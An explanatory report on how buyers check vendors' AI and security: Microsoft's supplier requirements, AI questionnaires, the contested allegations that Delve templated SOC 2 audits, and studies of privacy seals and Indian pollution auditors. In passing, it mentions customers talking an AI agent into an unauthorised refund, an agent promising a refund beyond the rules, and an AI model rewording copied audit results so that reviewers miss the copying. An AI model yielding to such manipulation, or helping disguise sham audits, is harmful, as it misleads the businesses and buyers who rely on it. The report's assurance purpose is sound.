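Version 12 also dropped two substantial duties, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026). Suppliers no longer have to (1) "red-team" their AI (have testers attack it) and fix the weaknesses before deployment, or (2) identify demographic groups that the system may serve worse. Schellman, which sells these assessments, describes the changes to Section K as mostly consolidation and refinement. That is fair for the overlapping rules on training and accountability, but no other requirement clearly replaces the two dropped duties.

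The requirement on demographic groups would have been especially useful to buyers of hiring tools. Microsoft (2024) required suppliers to disclose every group they knew to be at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women, and to document what justified any remaining differences in performance between groups. Version 12 still requires a risk assessment that considers bias, but a supplier can complete it without giving Microsoft a figure for any group.

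### A marketing agency and a hiring tool

Pennant, a fictional agency with twelve staff, writes announcements of new Office features before their launch. Its writers use another company's chatbot for first drafts, and Microsoft receives only the finished text. Ostler, also fictional, makes the résumé-scoring tool and sells Microsoft's recruiters access to it as an online service.

| | Pennant | Ostler |
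|---|---|---|
| Data | Confidential marketing plans | Applicants' résumés, which are personal data |
| AI role | Probably neither publisher nor deployer | Publisher |
| Yearly attestation | Probably a subset of the requirements | Most of the requirements, including Section K |
| Independent assurance on privacy and security | None | A full assessment, or ISO/IEC 27001 together with either ISO/IEC 27701 or an assessment of the privacy sections |
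| Independent assurance on AI | None, if Microsoft accepts its profile | An assessment of Section K, or ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Main AI evidence | Records of staff training in AI | Error rates, risk assessment, incident plan, failure log and monitoring procedures |

Pennant's requirements are light because Microsoft classes marketing material for unreleased software as only confidential. Material for an unreleased device is highly confidential, so if Pennant agreed to write about an unreleased laptop, it would need an independent assessment or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, even if its writers never used a chatbot.

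The chatbot that Pennant's writers use is harder to classify. The 2025 guide let suppliers answer "no" to the AI question if they only used Microsoft's Copilot or another company's AI, as long as that other company was not a subcontractor. The 2026 guide omits this exemption. Pennant doesn't fit the definition of a deployer well, because it gives Microsoft text, not a system. But SSPA also covers suppliers that merely use AI in their work, so Pennant should ask the SSPA team to review its case. If Microsoft treated it as a deployer, Pennant would have to pay for an assessment of Section K or get certified. If Pennant pastes launch plans into the chatbot, it should also ask whether the chatbot's owner counts as a subcontractor, since that would trigger independent assurance too.

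Ostler has much more to do. Its contract may also require an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the résumé service itself, and Microsoft does not accept a certificate for the data centre instead. Ostler could end up with three certificates, or with one certificate and an assessor's report on everything else.

Even so, Microsoft might not learn that a tool fails some groups more often than others, which is what it most needs to know. Suppose Ostler declares that its tool may miss up to 10% of qualified applicants. In a test on 1,000 qualified people, it misses 72 of the 900 who are under 40 (8%) and 28 of the 100 who are 40 or older (28%). The overall rate is exactly 10%, so Ostler is within its limit. Under the 2024 wording, Ostler would have had to disclose that older applicants were at risk once it knew of the gap, but under version 12 it can report only the overall 10%.

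The two companies' burdens differ mainly because of the data they hold and how they deliver their service. The effect of their AI on people now matters much less. If Pennant built a slogan generator and licensed it to Microsoft, it would need the same kind of assurance on Section K as Ostler. Under the 2025 guide, Ostler would almost certainly have needed ISO/IEC 42001, because a hiring tool affects people's "life opportunities", but Pennant would not have needed it.

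### What the independent assessor checks

If Ostler chooses an assessment, its assessor has to follow Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026). The assessor checks whether Ostler's attestation is accurate, but does not decide which requirements apply to Ostler. She compares each "compliant" answer with the evidence that Microsoft lists, and checks each "does not apply" answer against Ostler's contracts and orders.

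The assessor can give only four responses: compliant, local legal conflict, contractual conflict, or does not apply. The template has no response for a requirement that Ostler fails to meet, because Ostler must correct every failure before it submits the report. This benefits Microsoft, which gets a repaired system and not just a list of faults. But a supplier that passed at the first attempt and one that spent two months fixing its incident plan can both be marked compliant on every requirement. Microsoft can find out more from the assessor's remarks, where she is supposed to record any discrepancies, and from her test documents, which she is supposed to provide if Microsoft asks.

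Ostler chooses and pays the assessor, who may be an accountant, an ISO auditor or someone with a recognised privacy or security qualification. The assessor needs enough technical training to do the work, but Microsoft does not require a specific qualification in AI. Until version 12, suppliers had to use an assessor from Microsoft's preferred list for Section K, but Schellman notes that this rule no longer applies.

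If Ostler submits an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, it still has to attest to Section K, but no outsider needs to check those answers one by one. Microsoft accepts the certificate because it considers the standard a close match for Section K. The two match well on matters such as risk assessment and accountability, but less well on requirement 60, because the certifier audits Ostler against the standard and has no particular reason to check which error rates Ostler gave Microsoft.

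### What other buyers ask

Few customers can run a programme like this, so many send their vendors a standard questionnaire. One of the best known is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), published by the industry group Shared Assessments. Thousands of organisations use it, according to the group's *2026 SIG Workbook Updates*. The SIG gained a section on AI risk in its 2024 edition, according to *SIG 2024* by Mitratech, a company that licenses the questionnaire. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* explains that the 2026 edition has more on AI governance. Shared Assessments also maps the SIG to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework, according to its *SIG EV Questionnaire*. This mapping should help vendors reuse their evidence.

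The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire based on its AI Controls Matrix. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A buyer can use the questions to evaluate a vendor, or a vendor can answer them without being asked, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*.

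Vendors can publish their answers in a public registry through the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI scheme. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 1 as a self-assessment. Level 2 adds outside assurance based on ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, according to the Alliance's *STAR for AI FAQ* (2025). Vendors can also have software score their answers and add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge to their registry entry, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. Automated scoring might catch a vague or incomplete answer, but a well-written false one could still score well.

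The value of a questionnaire depends on the evidence a buyer requests with the answers. ProcessUnity, which sells software for managing supplier risk, planned to add eight AI controls to its questionnaire in March 2026. One question begins "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions" and asks whether the changes are auditable. Tarn, the fictional seller of a customer-service agent, could answer "yes" and attach a screenshot, but the complete log for the year would be better evidence. The buyer could then pick a date and ask Tarn to show which model, instructions and tools its customers were using that day. Because Tarn rents its model, it should also show how it finds out when the developer changes the model.

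ProcessUnity also asks whether AI systems "enforce retention and security policies" that respect data privacy. A written promise to delete conversations after 30 days would not show that Tarn deletes them. The buyer could ask Tarn to create a dummy customer, wait 31 days and then search its logs and backups for the record. Tarn should also provide the part of its contract that covers deletion by the model's developer.

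The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) covers controls such as "Implement model integrity checks". A vendor that hosts its own model could show that it regularly compares a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved version. Swapping the model file in a test and showing the buyer the resulting alert would be more convincing.

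Microsoft also has to satisfy its own customers. For 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, Microsoft provides a document explaining how its practices meet each requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, though this is still a first-party account.

The US government sets its terms through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, OMB told agencies to write contracts that let them monitor how the AI performs and that stop vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against ideological bias in large language models. In it, OMB told agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card that describes the product, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for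 more, such as evaluation results. Vendors write most of this material themselves, so it is closer to the self-attestation in Microsoft's programme than to the independent assessment.

### Whether the demands are worth the trouble

Many of the answers buyers collect this way go unchecked. Microsoft's staff review claims that a requirement does not apply or conflicts with a law or contract, and may ask the supplier to explain them. They do not routinely review an answer of "compliant" in the same way. A supplier that isn't sure whether it meets a requirement can therefore usually avoid this review by answering "compliant".

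Microsoft can discourage this by asking suppliers that have had no independent assessment for evidence at any time of year, and changing their status to red if they fail to provide it. How well this works depends on how often Microsoft asks, and its guide gives no figure. Even an unchecked attestation has some value, because the person who signs it certifies that they have read and understood the requirements, so the company cannot easily claim ignorance later. Filling in the form can also expose a gap, since a company that has never timed a rollback, for example, will have to find out how long one takes.

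Vendors also have reason to complain about repetition, since one with fifty customers may have to answer the same question in fifty slightly different forms. Public registries and certificates reduce this work but cannot replace every question. Ostler's incident plan is the same for all its customers, so it could publish a single answer. But a supermarket would learn very little about how Ostler's tool scores cashiers from its error rates for software engineers at Microsoft. Buyers could reasonably accept shared answers about how a vendor runs its company and ask their own questions about their intended use.

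Assessments burden small firms more because suppliers pay for them and some of the costs are fixed. A $20,000 assessment would take up 1% of a $2 million contract but half of a $40,000 one. Microsoft could reply that it asks for independent assurance according to risk, and that a small company can leak as many résumés as a large one. That is a good answer for Ostler but less convincing for Pennant, which cannot be sure whether using a chatbot will require an assessment. Microsoft could fix this by restoring the exemption for suppliers that only use other companies' AI. It could also restore the stricter rule for AI that affects people's life opportunities, so that Ostler would again face tougher checks than the maker of a slogan generator.

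## Delve: SOC 2 reports and the allegations of faked audits

Microsoft may accept a SOC 2 report in place of part of its own security assessment, and many smaller buyers ask their software vendors for little else. The report is worth having only if an independent accountant examined the vendor. In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, had been writing the accountants' conclusions for them, which Delve denies.

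SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules for SOC examinations, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign the report.

### What happens in a SOC 2 examination

The vendor's managers first describe the system they want the auditor to examine: the product, the people and software that run it, and the controls that protect it. They also sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the AICPA's trust services criteria. The five categories of criteria are security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others.

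The criteria are broad. One requires a company to restrict access to its systems, but the company decides how. Tarn, the fictional seller of a customer-service agent, might have a rule to close departing employees' accounts within one day. To test the rule, the auditor samples the employees who left and compares each person's last day with the date Tarn closed their accounts. If Tarn missed the deadline for any of them, the auditor records an exception.

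The auditor gives an opinion at the end. It is unqualified if she has no material reservations, qualified if a problem affects part of the system, and adverse if the problems are pervasive. If she couldn't get enough evidence, she declines to give an opinion. A few exceptions do not necessarily lead to a qualified opinion, because other controls may make up for them.

In a Type 1 examination, the auditor assesses the description and the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Tarn could pass a Type 1 examination the day after it wrote its rule on departing staff, but for a Type 2 report it needs a record of what it did each time somebody left.

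### How to read a report

A SOC 2 report usually has these parts.

| Part | Who is responsible for it | What a buyer should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Auditor | Type, dates, categories, the opinion and any reservations |
| Management's assertion | Vendor | The same scope as in the auditor's report |
| System description | Vendor | Which products it covers, which suppliers it leaves out, and what customers must do themselves |
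| Controls, tests and results | Vendor lists the controls; auditor writes the tests and results | Exceptions, and controls the auditor could not test |
| Other information (optional) | Vendor | Explanations that the auditor has not tested |

Suppose an electricity supplier receives Tarn's report in November. It is a Type 2 report on security, covers January to June, and has an unqualified opinion. Tarn launched a telephone version of its agent in August, so the report provides no evidence about that product. The description also leaves out the controls of the company whose model Tarn rents. Auditors permit this, but the supplier will need separate evidence about the model company, such as that company's SOC 2 report. The supplier will also have to remove its own former staff from Tarn's dashboard, because the description makes customers responsible for this.

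The auditor sampled 15 of the 40 people who left Tarn and found that two had kept their access for 11 days after leaving. Tarn says that its personnel software had stopped sending notices and that it fixed the fault in May. The supplier should ask whether either account was used in those 11 days, and whether Tarn has checked the 25 people outside the sample. An exception like this is also mildly reassuring about the auditor, since it suggests that she did test the sample.

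### What DeepDelver alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve sells software that collects evidence for audits, and it promised to make companies compliant in days. Its customers have included AI companies such as Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps, and Bland, which sells telephone agents.

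In December 2025 an anonymous email to several hundred customers alleged that Delve's audit reports were fraudulent and that the company had exposed many of them through a spreadsheet anyone could open. Kaushik wrote to customers that the claims were false and their reports valid, but he confirmed that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports. Three months later, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an online post, made a longer accusation. Its author claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with people at other customers.

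The post includes an analysis of 575 leaked files. After setting aside 81 forms for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and searched them for typical phrases. An awkward sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appeared in 493. Two other phrases, one ungrammatical and one close to meaningless, appeared in 492 and 493 files respectively. The search shows only that the reports shared these phrases, not that they were nearly identical. The files were also drafts, and 494 is not a count of customers, because at least one company had several entries in the spreadsheet and some entries were tests containing strings like "sdf".

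The shared phrases come from the system description, which the vendor is responsible for writing. A consultant may properly help write it, and the use of a template would explain the repetition. It would not excuse false statements, however, and DeepDelver's company did not have the software described in the "Endpoint Security Solution" sentence.

The auditor's test results are much harder to explain. Of the 494 drafts, 259 were for Type 2 reports, and according to DeepDelver all 259 had the same tests with the same results. In every one, the auditor had supposedly been unable to test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. If each of 259 separate companies had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that none of them lost a customer would be about 1 in 590,000. All the drafts also recorded no security incidents and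 no significant changes to key staff. The result listed for a control on cybersecurity insurance was about cyber incidents, not whether the company was insured.

Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had supplied a description of its business. An auditor can prepare a layout and perhaps the list of tests in advance, but cannot know the results before seeing the evidence.

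One draft stood out because the customer, Duos Edge, had written its own detailed description, but the tests and results were still the standard ones. Duos Edge, which belongs to a listed company, stated that the examination covered all five categories of the criteria, but DeepDelver found controls and tests only for security. A buyer could have noticed this without the leak by checking the report for privacy tests.

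Another draft had the name of one audit firm, Accorian, on the cover and the licence number of a different firm, Accorp, in the auditor's report. DeepDelver takes this as a sign that the firms were interchangeable. It might also be a clerical error, although an odd one if each firm wrote its own reports.

### Trust pages and ready-made evidence

A trust page is a public web page on which a vendor lists its certificates and security controls. Buyers often look there first, and a good page can make a questionnaire unnecessary. DeepDelver collected 322 trust pages that Delve hosted for customers whose only listed framework was SOC 2. The same 51 controls appeared on 321 of them. The exception, Aura AI, also listed controls for European data protection law.

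Companies that pursue the same standard need many of the same controls, so the matching lists prove little. A more serious charge is that customers could publish the full list before doing any work. DeepDelver's company did so, and its page advertised a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) and data recovery exercises that never took place. The page had not changed when the company finished the process. If that was typical, the pages listed the controls in Delve's template whether or not the customer had them.

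DeepDelver also describes forms that Delve had filled in beforehand, including minutes of a board meeting, ten business risks and the responses to three imaginary security incidents. Customers could accept them with a click. The author's company accepted the minutes although the meeting had never happened. DeepDelver alleges that when employees had not done their security training, Delve itself marked the training as complete and supplied the evidence.

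Many companies use templates for meeting minutes, and a blank one is harmless. It becomes false evidence when someone adds a date and presents it as the record of a real meeting. By this account, the customer and Delve share the blame. DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when these led to false answers on buyers' questionnaires. The admission makes the account somewhat more believable because it embarrasses DeepDelver, but the source is still an anonymous and angry former customer.

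Even genuine evidence may have been insufficient for a Type 2 report. Delve asked employees to upload screenshots of their laptops' security settings just once. If it is clear whose laptop it was, a screenshot from 3 April can show that the laptop was encrypted that day, but not that it was still encrypted in June. Yet the draft reports described daily scans of workstations and recorded no exceptions.

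The low price might also have been a warning. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 and settled for $6,000, which covered SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour.

### What Delve says

Delve replied within days. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company doesn't issue audit reports. It collects information, gives the auditor access to the evidence, and provides a draft for the customer to edit. Independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve considers overlapping language normal because compliance companies work from standard sets of controls. It calls its minutes and policies starting points that customers are supposed to revise.

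In a second statement in early April, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering free new audits and penetration tests to all active customers, and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also accused the anonymous author of buying Delve's service under false pretences, stealing internal data and using it in a smear campaign.

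Both sides therefore agree that the audit spreadsheet was Delve's and that Delve gave customers draft reports and pre-filled minutes. Kaushik's claim that the documents were stolen, if true, would affect the author's legal position but would not show that the documents are fake. The sides disagree about whether Delve wrote the auditors' results and whether the auditors checked any evidence before signing.

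Delve's best defence is that an auditor could, in principle, have replaced every ready-made result in the drafts before signing. DeepDelver compared the draft report for a company called Ziina with the final one and found that the only difference was Accorp's digital signature. The post illustrates the same match for Cluely, an AI start-up, and asserts it for every other company in the spreadsheet. Two examples don't establish the claim for all 494, but each customer could easily check it by comparing its own final report with the draft. Delve could have responded by publishing, with customers' permission, some reports in which the auditor had changed the results. Neither of Delve's statements addresses the 259 matching sets of tests.

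Delve also states that auditors provided the templates it used. That might reduce Delve's share of the blame, but it would not help the customers, because a result that an auditor wrote before seeing the evidence is no better than one that Delve wrote.

DeepDelver names Accorp as Delve's main auditor for SOC 2 and Gradient Certification as its main certifier for ISO/IEC 27001. DeepDelver alleges that both are Indian "certification mills" that sign whatever they receive and have little more than a postal address in the United States. Delve described the firms in its network as established and accredited, and Kaushik did not say which ones he was removing. The important questions are whether the firm that signed held a valid licence and whether somebody competent examined the evidence. Working from India is not misconduct in itself, since many respectable accounting firms employ staff there.

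The allegations do not cover every auditor Delve's customers used. Prescient Assurance audited Lovable, and DeepDelver accepts that Prescient's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, though the system description still contained Delve's standard text. DeepDelver says Prescient did not test many of the security measures it described, because they were not on the list of controls.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", The Tech reports. Delve's customers may have the most to lose. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certifications if they are flawed. A vendor that told a hospital it had passed an audit made that statement itself, even if another company prepared the paperwork.

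### LiteLLM and the question of cause

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets programmers use many companies' AI models through a single interface. Its maker, Berrie AI, had used Delve for compliance. In March 2026, the same month as DeepDelver's post, attackers compromised LiteLLM and reached some of its corporate users through it.

One of these was Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing Mercor, says the stolen data reportedly totals several terabytes and may include sensitive information about candidates and contractors. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* counted at least four proposed class actions and reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. Hausfeld filed its own proposed class action on 21 April.

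One of the lawsuits also names Berrie AI and Delve as defendants, according to a Business Insider article that ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reposted. The complaint refers to the whistleblower's claims about Delve. The timing is weak evidence that a fake audit let the attackers in.

Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers. Suppose a software company has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious breach in any year, whoever audits it. Among 1,700 such companies, the chance of at least one serious breach in any month would be about 25%. The true rate may be higher or lower, but a company with that many customers will sooner or later have a customer whose breach makes the news. Companies with honest SOC 2 reports also suffer breaches, because an auditor tests a sample of controls and does not guarantee that they will stop every attack.

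Suppose the attackers used a stolen password to publish a malicious version of the software. To show that a false audit contributed, the plaintiffs might need to show that Berrie AI's report described a control requiring a second person to approve each release, that no such control existed, that an honest auditor would have noticed, and that Berrie AI would then have fixed the problem before March. If the attackers got in by a route that no control in the report was meant to block, a better audit would probably have made no difference.

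Whether Mercor relied on the audit is a separate question. Programmers often install open-source software without asking for a SOC 2 report. If Mercor never looked at Berrie AI's compliance documents, a false report could not have influenced its decision to use LiteLLM. If it chose LiteLLM because of those documents, it may have been misled, even if the audit had nothing to do with how the attackers got in.

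None of this clears Delve. Better evidence would come from comparing breach rates among Delve's customers with those of similar companies that used other auditors, or from having investigators trace the attack and check each relevant control against the report.

### Who audits the auditors

The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, but its inspections do not cover SOC 2 work. The main check on that work is peer review. About every three years, accountants from outside the firm examine its system for managing quality and a selection of its engagements, and give the firm a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. The firm under review usually hires its reviewer, much as a vendor hires its auditor. Researchers have tested this arrangement experimentally in factory audits.

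A traditional peer review could easily miss the pattern DeepDelver described. A reviewer who read one of the 259 drafts might find it clumsy but complete, with a result beside every test. She would become suspicious only when she read a second and found the same results, including the missing word in "because there no security incidents".

The AICPA now wants reviewers to make that comparison. In a May 2026 alert, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the institute warned that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. It said reviewers should find out how much a firm depends on outside compliance platforms and whether the firm finishes its work implausibly fast. If the risk looks high, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports.

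Peer reviewers look for risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and testing procedures that are identical across clients. If a firm has not adapted its work to each client's risks, the reviewer should class the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning they departed materially from professional standards. The firm may then receive a worse peer review report and have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to check completed work. Since June, AICPA staff have also planned to contact review leaders early in the process when a firm has SOC 2 clients. In some cases a specialist re-examines the reviewer's work.

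The guidance does not name Delve. In February 2026, before DeepDelver's post, the institute's journal published an article warning that promises of "fast and easy" examinations threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

Comparing five files is a sensible test that takes little effort. If a firm copied its results into every report, almost any two would reveal the copying. The test would work less well if the firm varied the wording, or had an AI model vary it, while still checking nothing. To catch that, the reviewer has to check the underlying evidence, including the list of people who left, the dates and the system's own records. Peer reviews are also infrequent, so a firm that passed in 2025 might sign hundreds of reports before its next one.

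Buyers can look up the audit firm's licence with the state board of accountancy and ask for its latest peer review report. They can also compare the audit results with what they know about the vendor. A former customer of Tarn who left in March would know that something was wrong with a report that showed no customers leaving between January and June.

### No criteria for AI

Even an honest SOC 2 report may contain very little about a vendor's AI. The trust services criteria date from 2017 and include nothing specific to AI. In 2022 the AICPA revised the accompanying "points of focus", which suggest how to apply the criteria, but that revision included nothing specific to AI either. No criterion requires Tarn to measure how often its agent invents an answer, or to test whether a customer can talk it into an unauthorised refund.

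Auditors therefore apply the general criteria. The change management criterion can cover a new model or new instructions for the agent, as well as ordinary code. The access criteria can cover who may edit those instructions or read customers' conversations. The supplier criteria can cover the developer whose model Tarn rents, and the monitoring criteria can cover alerts about strange behaviour. If Tarn lists its release gate as a control, the auditor will test whether updates went through it. If Tarn leaves the gate out but manages software changes in some other reasonable way, the report may not mention the model.

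The choice of categories affects which problems an auditor looks for. Suppose that Tarn's agent tells a customer that she will get a £200 refund when the supplier's rules allow only £20. A report on security alone might record no problem, because nobody has broken into anything. If the report also covered processing integrity, the auditor would have reason to ask how Tarn makes sure that the agent's output is accurate. A buyer who cares about refunds should check whether Tarn's report includes that category, because many vendors leave it out.

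A vendor can also ask its auditor to examine it against additional criteria in the same engagement, which accountants call SOC 2+. These criteria might come from ISO/IEC 42001, or from NIST's AI framework if the auditor can make its outcomes measurable. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA has since added a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Until buyers can rely on such an offering, they should ask the vendor which controls in its SOC 2 report apply to the model and its instructions, and read the auditor's tests of those controls first.

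## Evidence from web privacy seals and factory audits

Delve disputes the allegations against it, and one company's conduct would prove little about certificates in general. Researchers have better data from other industries. An economist compared websites with and without a privacy seal, and a team of economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred Indian factories.

### When a certificate helps a buyer

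In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain why buyers need help. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers will only pay the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and then the price falls too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A vendor that pays for safety staff and testing can't charge more for its product if a careless rival makes the same claims and buyers can't tell the two apart. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

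A reliable seller can try to set itself apart with a signal, such as a certificate. Michael Spence, another economist, showed in the 1970s that this works only if the signal costs unreliable sellers more than it earns them but is still worthwhile for reliable ones. Suppose a certificate brings a vendor $50,000 in extra profit. A vendor with good controls already has most of the evidence and spends $20,000 on the audit. A careless vendor would have to spend $80,000, mostly on building the controls, so it doesn't apply for the certificate. But if the auditor accepts ready-made minutes and a few screenshots, the careless vendor might get certified for $10,000. Both vendors will then get certified, and buyers won't be able to use the certificate to tell them apart.

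Most certificates probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 1,000 vendors apply for one, and 70% of them are reliable. If 95% of the reliable vendors and 90% of the unreliable ones pass, 665 of the 935 certified vendors are reliable. A buyer who sees the certificate can then be 71% confident that the vendor is reliable, barely more than the 70% she started with. If only 30% of the unreliable vendors pass, her confidence rises to 88%. The certificate's value therefore depends heavily on how often unreliable vendors pass, which certifiers rarely know and even more rarely publish.

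The value of a certificate also depends on which vendors apply. Suppose that all the unreliable vendors apply, because they need the reassurance to make sales, but half of the reliable ones rely on their reputations instead. With the lenient auditor, only 55% of certified vendors would be reliable, compared with 92% of uncertified ones. A buyer would do better to choose an uncertified vendor, even though the auditor passes reliable applicants slightly more often than unreliable ones. Economists call this adverse selection. A strict auditor can overcome it. If only 30% of the unreliable applicants passed, 79% of certified vendors would be reliable, compared with 64% of uncertified ones.

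### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether these sites deserved more trust than others. He used traffic data from a large US internet provider to identify about half a million of the most popular sites, then checked which were on TRUSTe's January 2006 member list. He did the same for a smaller scheme, BBBOnLine.

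To find out how the sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites' safety. Its software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. It checked the sites for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

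| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One site with the seal, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and entering a single email address there led to 485 emails a week. Another belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software reinstalled itself after users deleted it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

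Certified sites tended to be complicated, which gave them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and might alone have explained the link between the seal and bad behaviour. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link was weaker but still statistically significant.

Edelman blames TRUSTe's lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In a separate post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman points out that certifiers are unlikely to set tough rules when they earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection.

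BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of its sites were bad, when about seven would have been typical for a group that size, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's figures show BBBOnLine's sites doing slightly worse than typical, although he writes that the good result held. BBBOnLine also had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Careful checking may be hard to sell when a quicker seal is available.

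TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings. The failure rate doesn't show whether the right applicants failed, and a site can improve its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails. The second claim does expose a limit of the study, which compared certified sites with other sites and could not measure whether certification had improved the certified ones.

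SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as bundling spyware. Edelman defends using these tests because users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems a fair way to judge the seal's value to users, but a less fair way to judge whether TRUSTe applied its own rules. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Edelman suggests that a misleading seal can survive if users are slow to notice the problem, because early members with good reputations make the seal look trustworthy and worse companies then benefit from that trust. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it also covers less popular sites.) The comparison assumes that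 sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

TRUSTe's members paid its fees, but Edelman couldn't test whether a different payment arrangement would have made it stricter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator.

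The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of the plants carried on as before. For the others, which the researchers chose at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
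- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also visited some of the plants under the old system and found that auditors there were inventing results. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% that were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The low price should have raised suspicion, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

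The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of the smoke readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

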